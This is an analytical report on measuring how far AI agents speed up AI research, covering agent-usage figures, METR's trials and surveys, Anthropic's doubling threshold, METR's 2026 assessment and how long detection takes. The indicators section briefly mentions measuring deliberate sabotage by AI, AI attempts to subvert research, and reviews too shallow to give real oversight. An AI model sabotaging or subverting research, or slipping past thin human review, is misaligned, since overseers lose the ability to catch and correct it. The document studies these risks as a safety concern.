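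OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much work people delegate to agents by how long the agents run. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, up from less than one before June. The median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

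These figures measure inputs to the research. An agent may finish a day's human work in an hour, or run all night with an error that a person would have noticed at once, so 3.1 agent-days could be worth more or less than one person's day. The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring results. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments anyway.

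OpenAI also noticed that its researchers were asking one another for less help. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This anecdotal evidence suggests that agents had removed a real delay, which a count of running hours can't show.

The most informative figures measure how often agents succeed at the work researchers give them. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcome of each task and estimate how long it would have taken a person. Over the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives later results for work done without human help.

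| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. By Amdahl's law, the work that agents do badly will increasingly limit how fast AI development can go.

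Anthropic's corresponding figure looks much better. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks. But the two companies sort tasks by difficulty in different ways and each relies on its own AI judge, so the rise in each company's figure is more informative than the difference between the two.

### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers don't have to guess what would have happened without AI, because some of the work is done without it. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

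This result is often cited against claims of large productivity gains, but the AI tools tested are now far out of date. The more lasting finding is that skilled people misjudged even the direction of the effect on their own work, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (confidence interval 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both results unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger.

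The trial had problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were not submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI helps with most, the measured saving is only 10%.

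Timing the work had also become difficult, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but they would also mean no longer studying people's real work, which was one of the original trial's strengths.

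### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are cheaper and can include people who would never agree to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about gains in speed and value. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display ten times faster than by hand, but gain little value if the display isn't important to the project.

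The median respondent reported working three times as fast on the tasks they did with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR asked the question. One version asked how long respondents would take to produce equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of them, working without AI, an employer would need to replace them. METR asked one question about several dates, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

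METR gives reasons to think these answers are too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also over-represent people with strong feelings about AI.

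In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The poll asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects that the true increase was somewhat lower. In a smaller survey that METR describes, four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding. Neither survey shows that the company's research was moving four times as fast.

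METR recommends asking managers instead of the people doing the work, and asking about value instead of speed. Managers may judge a team's results more realistically, but they also have to imagine how the team would perform without AI.

### Coding, research and overall progress

These estimates measure different things and can differ widely, though people often quote them as if they were interchangeable. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described the leading companies at the start of April 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He guessed that AI cut the human time needed for many individual tasks to between a third and a tenth. But he estimated that it sped up engineering as a whole by a factor of only 1.6 at Anthropic and OpenAI, and overall AI progress by a factor of 1.15 or 1.2.

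The first drop comes from the choice of tasks. People do more of the work that AI makes easy, so asking how long today's work would take without AI exaggerates the benefit. Greenblatt instead asks how much faster people would have to work without AI to be as happy as they are with it.

The rest of the drop can be followed step by step. Greenblatt doesn't say how much research labour is engineering, so suppose it is three-quarters. Kwa relays Greenblatt's rough estimate that research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. Greenblatt also thinks that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, while larger training runs and more data supply the rest. With 70%, the calculation looks like this:

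| What speeds up | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Greenblatt's estimate | 1.6 |
| All research labour | 1.6^0.75 | 1.42 |
| Progress in algorithms, with the same compute | 1.42^0.55 | 1.21 |
| Overall AI progress | 1 + 0.7 × 0.21 | 1.15 |

A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had made its engineers 60% more productive, its research labour 42% more productive and its overall progress 15% faster. The weights are uncertain, but each figure will be smaller than the one before it if AI helps mainly with engineering and the company has no extra compute.

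Kwa uses the same relation to explain why his estimate is so much higher than Anthropic's. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's progress. Kwa's basic estimate is that AI makes researchers 2.83 times as productive, but this would make research as a whole only 1.77 times as fast, because experiments still need chips. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research to double in speed.

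AI progress can speed up by much more than AI labour alone would cause. In Kwa's example, researchers become 3.5 times as productive while a company's computing power grows eightfold over two years. AI labour doubles the speed of research and the extra chips multiply it by another 2.5, making it about five times as fast as before. Society has to respond to the whole increase, whatever caused it, so METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic measured how fast the models themselves were improving.

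### Which figures would show people leaving the loop

Two groups of researchers have proposed fuller lists of indicators. Toner and colleagues, reporting in January 2026 on the Georgetown workshop, suggested three kinds: general abilities, such as completing long or badly specified tasks; scores on AI research tests; and signs from inside companies. The first two are leading indicators because they may rise before companies automate much of their work. Signs from inside companies usually appear later, but they reflect what AI actually does there. They include spending on staff, agents and compute, hiring and layoffs, the size of the tasks people delegate, and the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one.

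The workshop report rates two of the internal signs as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: researchers' impressions, and measurements of research progress, such as how much less compute a new method needs for the same result. It also suggests watching whether people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, they may still be needed even as AI takes over much of their present work.

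Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and suggest how a company could collect each one.

| Source | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how much deliberate sabotage the company's checks catch; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given score |
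| Staff surveys | AI use and reported productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at each level of review; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | The number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; which actions AI may take with or without human approval |

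The list is meant to track the extent of automation and what Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Faster coding can narrow this gap if people use the time they save to check more carefully, or widen it if they start more projects instead.

Most of the metrics can't distinguish human-directed improvement from autonomous improvement. Code output, test scores, agent hours and compute's share of spending would all rise in either case. The number of researchers could fall even if people still direct the work, because a company may stop hiring junior engineers and keep the people who make the important decisions. The useful indicators track who evaluates changes and who decides whether to adopt them, since people would have to give up both steps for improvement to become autonomous.

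| Indicator | If people are only working faster | If people are leaving the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less coding, more choosing and checking | Less checking as well |
| High-stakes decisions, such as which model to train | AI advises, and people examine the reasons | People routinely accept AI's choice, or AI decides |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Small and easy to undo | Starting large training runs or adopting a new model |
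| Human review and intervention | Falls only where AI makes fewer mistakes | Falls even where mistakes are as common as before |

The list of permitted actions is the easiest of these to verify, because an outside inspector could read the written rules. But a rule that a person must approve every change provides little oversight if one reviewer approves 200 an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. A company would have to publish the time spent on review and the defects that reviewers missed, along with the rules.

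Even then, someone has to decide how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the 14 metrics don't set a clear limit, and that defects become visible only after oversight has failed. It adds that the sabotage experiments test whether automated checks would catch a hostile AI system more than they test whether the people in charge understand the research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues do include understanding in their definition of oversight, but a record of how researchers spend their time can't show whether they understood what they read.

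The companies publish little about these indicators. OpenAI's September report comes closest. It sorts its agents' output by kind of work, and high-level planning is only a minimal part. The report measures output in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Writing a large program takes many thousands of tokens, but choosing which of two models to train can take one sentence. Planning would therefore be a tiny share of the total even if agents made every decision.

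## The 2026 assessment of Anthropic

In the late summer and autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's own safety policy sets its threshold for AI-driven progress at a doubling, so even a small error in METR's estimate could change whether the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

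### The threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, calls this threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities "twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate" from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also be "plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D", rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

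The words "or expect" let Anthropic declare the threshold met before progress has doubled. "Fastest sustained rate" makes the threshold harder to meet, because the comparison is with the best earlier period rather than an average one. "Plausibly" makes it easier to meet, since nobody has to prove that AI was the cause. A company whose staff still choose every goal and approve every change could meet both conditions, because neither requires AI to work without people.

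### From the February report to the November statement

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for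 signs of acceleration.

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then, models scored too high on its best task-based tests for those tests to measure further gains. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Anthropic said publicly that the help from AI was significant but had not yet doubled the pace of research.

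The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

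Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "twice as fast", which can mean two things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August estimate as a comparison with how fast research would move without AI. The policy uses an acceleration factor, which is the present rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, so without AI the company would now progress at 80% of its earlier pace. If AI doubles that pace, the acceleration factor is only 1.6. Faster growth in computing power could instead push the factor above AI's own contribution.

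In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy treats an expected doubling of the pace like an observed one, so Anthropic did not have to say whether its current models had already caused one.

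### What METR could examine

METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took about half a year of one person's work. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR says it also saw measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), so it depended heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

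METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. It criticised Anthropic anyway, but Anthropic decided what METR could examine.

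### From benchmark scores to an acceleration factor

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's technical reports, explains that the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It combines them using item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different tests. In its usual form,

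expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

Here, θ (theta) is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The fitted values are those that best match all the known scores at once. This puts two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks used to test them. The links between Anthropic's internal benchmarks and the public ones are sparse, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's published scores.

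To look for an acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time and fit a line in two pieces, one on each side of a chosen date:

acceleration factor = slope after the date / slope before the date.

METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. On this estimate, Anthropic's progress in the last year would have taken almost two years at the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the scores give quite different results.

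| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| A one-off jump with Claude Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 and 2.9 |

The third row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redrew METR's graph. Mythos is a larger family of models than Opus, and a larger model can raise scores once without making later progress any faster. A connected two-piece line cannot show a sudden jump, so it turns the jump into a steeper slope. If the analysis allows for a jump, a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well, but a jump with no change of slope does not. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models decide this point, because someone who saw only the public ones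 could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

METR offers two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. The reference period may also have been unusually slow, which would matter because the comparison required under the policy is with the fastest earlier rate. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

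All these figures concern well-specified tasks. METR and Epoch AI found in their own tests that models are worse at work that people have to judge as a whole, and METR is uncertain how far the acceleration applies to such work.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's account, and METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, since anyone worried about the pace of AI would not want every company to have this information.

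The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can see the AECI scores and fit their own lines, as dprkay did, so they can check that benchmark scores are rising faster. But Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking AI is mainly responsible, so readers can't assess that conclusion. They also can't check the METR finding that forecasters need most, which is that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

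Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing all of it might have caused more disagreement than it resolved.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

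The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests an explanation in which AI plays no part. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024, its scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

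This agrees with METR about late 2025 but not about the months since, when METR thinks AI has been the main cause. The public scores can't show which view is right, because OpenAI's faster trend also held steady after 2024. If AI's help had been growing, one might expect Anthropic's scores to curve upwards instead of following a new straight line, but there are too few models to tell which they are doing.

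Cotra shows that METR's explanation also implies a surprisingly large gain in researchers' productivity. Suppose that better algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, because 2.5 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute gets no extra boost, labour must increase about sixfold (2.5² = 6.25).

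Cotra's own range is fourfold to ninefold. It rises to about tenfold after allowing for faster research also using up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa's estimate from code output in July was only about 2.5-fold. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely if it meant that employees did all their work four times as fast.

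### Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a way to explain the acceleration with a much smaller gain in productivity. The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, the same one that Kwa used:

speed of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If labour doubles and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If both double, progress is twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become K times as productive has a strong incentive to give them K times as much computing power for experiments, since their extra ideas would otherwise have to wait for chips. Progress then speeds up by

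K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

Going by the exponents, AI accounts for 55% of this gain and the extra compute for 45%. If these shares apply to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, AI's share of the whole falls to 44%, experiment compute accounts for 36%, and other factors account for the remaining 20%. This does not conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are separate from the runs that produce finished models.

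The required gain in productivity also becomes more believable. If experiment compute grows in step with labour, researchers need to be only 2.5 times as productive for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This agrees with Kwa's estimate, which doesn't prove that Tadepalli is right but removes the need to believe that Anthropic's researchers do ten days' work in one.

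However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic has not published how much compute its experiments use. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This growth may not explain an acceleration, because if spending has grown fourfold every year, it was already growing that fast in the reference period. Experiment compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before, and that can't be determined from the company's total spending.

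Extra compute may also have been expensive, since Anthropic would have had to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI model's summary of Tadepalli's post, reports a calculation that this would raise AI's share of the joint gain from 55% to 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. By the same formula, a company facing such costs would give only about 23% more compute to researchers whose productivity had doubled. Tadepalli finds this implausible for a company that must think about its chips constantly.

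The disagreement is also partly about what it means for AI to cause something. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company doubles their compute, so that progress doubles. Progress would have been 1.46 times as fast with AI alone and 1.37 times as fast with the extra compute alone. Removing AI would therefore eliminate 63% of the gain, and removing the extra compute would eliminate 54%. These losses add up to more than the whole gain because each input makes the other more useful, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. METR may have also credited AI with the benefit of the extra compute, since that compute was worth adding only once AI had made researchers more productive. Barlark reports that Tadepalli offers this as a charitable reading of the 80%.

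### How long recognition took

The faster trend in Anthropic's scores began around October 2025. By mid-July 2026, the company's private estimate of AI's effect was just below 2. Outsiders learned that the pace had roughly doubled only on 5 November, about a year after the change began, from a team that had spent eleven weeks inside the company. The delay in recognising AI's part may have been shorter, because other factors probably contributed at first.

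According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

People still directed the work during the acceleration. METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Bot Mutiny notes that some researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change.

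## How much warning the indicators can give

Capability scores are the most direct evidence that AI progress has sped up, but they can take most of a year to show it. Other indicators move sooner but are weaker evidence that an acceleration will follow. Anyone who relies on these indicators must choose between acting early on a signal that may be wrong and waiting while much of the faster progress happens.

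### Early, simultaneous and late signals

Companies can't usefully delegate research to AI systems until the systems are able to do it. The delegated work then has to make researchers more productive, and its results have to go into a new model before scores can rise. The indicators tend to move in the same order. A false alarm occurs when an indicator rises even though AI isn't speeding up progress, and a missed alarm occurs when an indicator stays flat even though AI is speeding it up.

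| Indicator | When it moves | False alarm | Missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Before | Agents pass the tests, but a lack of chips or judgement still limits real research | The tests cover only engineering, or models already pass them all |
| Share of work delegated | Before | Agents do extra work that matters little | AI takes over a few important decisions, which are a tiny share of the work |
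| Uplift | During | Staff overestimate how much AI helps them | Staff stop counting tasks that AI has taken over completely |
| Capability trend | After | People find a better method, or a company uses more compute | Scatter hides the change, or the best models stay inside the company |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that surveys could miss uplift from AI, because researchers may no longer see an automated task as part of their job. They also warn that staff numbers could stay high or even grow, because people become more valuable while a few essential tasks still need them.

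Toner and colleagues class signs from inside companies as late indicators, but delegating work to AI still comes before any acceleration it causes. Anthropic introduced its coding agent about eight months before its capability trend steepened, though factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of that change.

Test scores may give the least warning about the hardest work. Toner and colleagues expect little evidence of progress in setting research directions until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to progress from engineering to running experiments, and from there to having ideas.

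### How long a doubling takes to show

An invented example shows why capability scores are slow to reveal a change. Suppose an index of AI ability has long risen by 15 points a year, then begins to rise by 30. A company releases a model every two months, and the scores scatter around the trend by about 3 points because some models suit the tests better than others. To find the new pace, an analyst fits a line to the scores since the change. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to push the slope of that line from its true value:

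standard error = scatter / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12)).

Here, n is the number of releases and d is the time between them, a sixth of a year. With five releases, the square root is 3.16, so the standard error is 3 / (0.167 × 3.16), or 5.7 points a year. The extra slope of 15 points a year is 2.6 times the standard error.

| Releases | Months since the change | Extra slope, in standard errors | Chance of so large a rise if nothing had changed | Progress made, in months at the old pace |
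|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 12% | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.9 | 3% | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.6 | 0.4% | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.02% | 20 |

Analysts often accept that the pace has changed when their estimate differs from the old pace by about two standard errors. With four releases, the difference falls just short of that. Five releases are enough, but they take eight months, and by then AI has made as much progress as it used to make in sixteen. Even with five, chance can push the estimate down, so this rule would miss a real doubling about a quarter of the time. The example also makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes the analyst knows the old pace exactly and when the change began.

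A larger acceleration can be detected sooner, but no less progress will have happened by then. If the pace had quadrupled, three releases over four months would be enough to detect it, but those four months would have brought as much progress as sixteen months at the old pace.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and tested it on simulated data. The method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, partly because the simulations included 40 to 120 new models a year instead of six. It also gave many false alarms, reporting an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to decide what to investigate further, not as proof.

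Scatter affected their results more than anything else. When they made it eight times as large, detection took about four times as long, roughly as the formula above predicts. In the invented example, halving the scatter would cut the wait from eight months to four, while testing a new model every month instead of every two would cut it only to six. A wider and harder set of tests could therefore give more warning than more frequent releases, although it can't remove the scatter that comes from real differences between models.

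### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend that earlier Claude models had followed on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, put the new pace of improvement at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on where the faster trend began. The highest figure starts the new trend at the model just before Mythos Preview, so it depends on a single step between two models. The score itself was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough for the new model.

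Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the rise. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, who said the models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but could not publish the details. It also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

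Others suspected that a larger training run had caused the jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations: chance or catching up with competitors, unusually large training compute, a new general ability to work as an agent, and AI-assisted research. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large and that the jump might be a one-off.

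Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1 point above it. The difference fits the explanation that Mythos Preview gained from its size, but it doesn't show whether research had sped up, because the two models belong to different families.

Even if AI had caused the whole rise, the cause would have been the earlier models that helped build Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote, "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." To judge how much Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors, the company had to rely on uplift, which its staff estimated at about fourfold.

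Anthropic estimated that uplift would have to be roughly fortyfold, about ten times the fourfold gain found in the survey, to double the pace of progress. If progress depends on a fixed power of uplift, a fourfold gain would make it only about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa also used, gives about 1.8 times if better algorithms supply 70% of progress, which is close to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. Better surveys alone would not settle this, because the disagreement is about how much research depends on labour rather than compute.

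dprkay's version of METR's graph showed that by November the scores fitted both a one-off jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. Someone who dismissed the April result as the effect of a larger model would probably have been partly right but still missed the acceleration.

### A faster trend that AI did not cause

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. It compared several curves by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. The best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

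The change came with heavier use of reinforcement learning and models that apply more computing power to each answer. Ho and colleagues date it slightly earlier, to April 2024, and estimate that the pace rose 1.95-fold. An alarm set to trigger at a doubling would have nearly gone off at a time when AI agents could do little research.

The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies have not trained them much for these conditions. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where machines can check the answers. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change there.

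The timing of releases can cause false alarms too. If companies release small updates more often, the best score on record can appear to rise faster even though the underlying pace is the same. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in the days between releases with a straight line, and its main conclusions did not change.

Anthropic uses the absence of overall acceleration to rule out a problem, arguing that AI can't be speeding up progress if progress has not sped up. This is reasonable if other conditions stay the same, but if ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help could offset the slowdown and leave the trend straight. A straight trend is also weak evidence for the first several months after a speedup begins, when even a doubling of the rate of progress would probably not show.

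### What shortens the warning

The eight months in the invented example depends on outsiders being able to test each model as soon as it is ready. If the company first uses every model internally for three months, outsiders detect the change three months later. In that time, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in six months at the old pace.

A growing delay could hide the acceleration completely. Suppose the company still finishes a model every two months, each 5 points better than the last, but releases one only every four months, in order. The public scores then rise by 15 points a year, as before. After a year, the company has finished six new models and released three. Even a careful outside analyst would see no break in the trend. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin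 to act outside the company.

Secrecy can also hide why AI progress sped up, even when the pace is public, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment did. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the cause is a feedback loop, a better training method or more chips. This uncertainty delays a response because each side can wait for more data.

Companies also have reasons to influence the measures. High benchmark scores attract customers, so companies may train for the tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on benchmarks that companies advertise with scores on others. Models did slightly better on the advertised ones, by about two months' worth of progress, but the difference could have been due to chance. If a measure triggered costly safeguards, companies would instead have a reason to keep it low. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that researchers might also understate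 AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputation.

Warning time also shrinks as the time between model generations does. If a new model takes six months to build, a quarterly report comes out twice per generation. If it takes one month, three generations pass between reports, and the model a report describes may be three generations old. Detection can be quicker when models come out more often, but people don't pass laws or build factories any faster. In the earlier example, a doubling brought a dangerous ability from 48 months away to 24, and spending 8 months confirming the doubling would leave 16 to respond.

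### Data that would lengthen it

Companies already have, or could easily collect, much of the missing information. The following schedule draws largely on measures proposed by Toner and colleagues and by Chan, Padarath and colleagues.

| What a company would report | How often | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of every model it uses internally, with the date of first use | With each new model | Removes the wait for public release |
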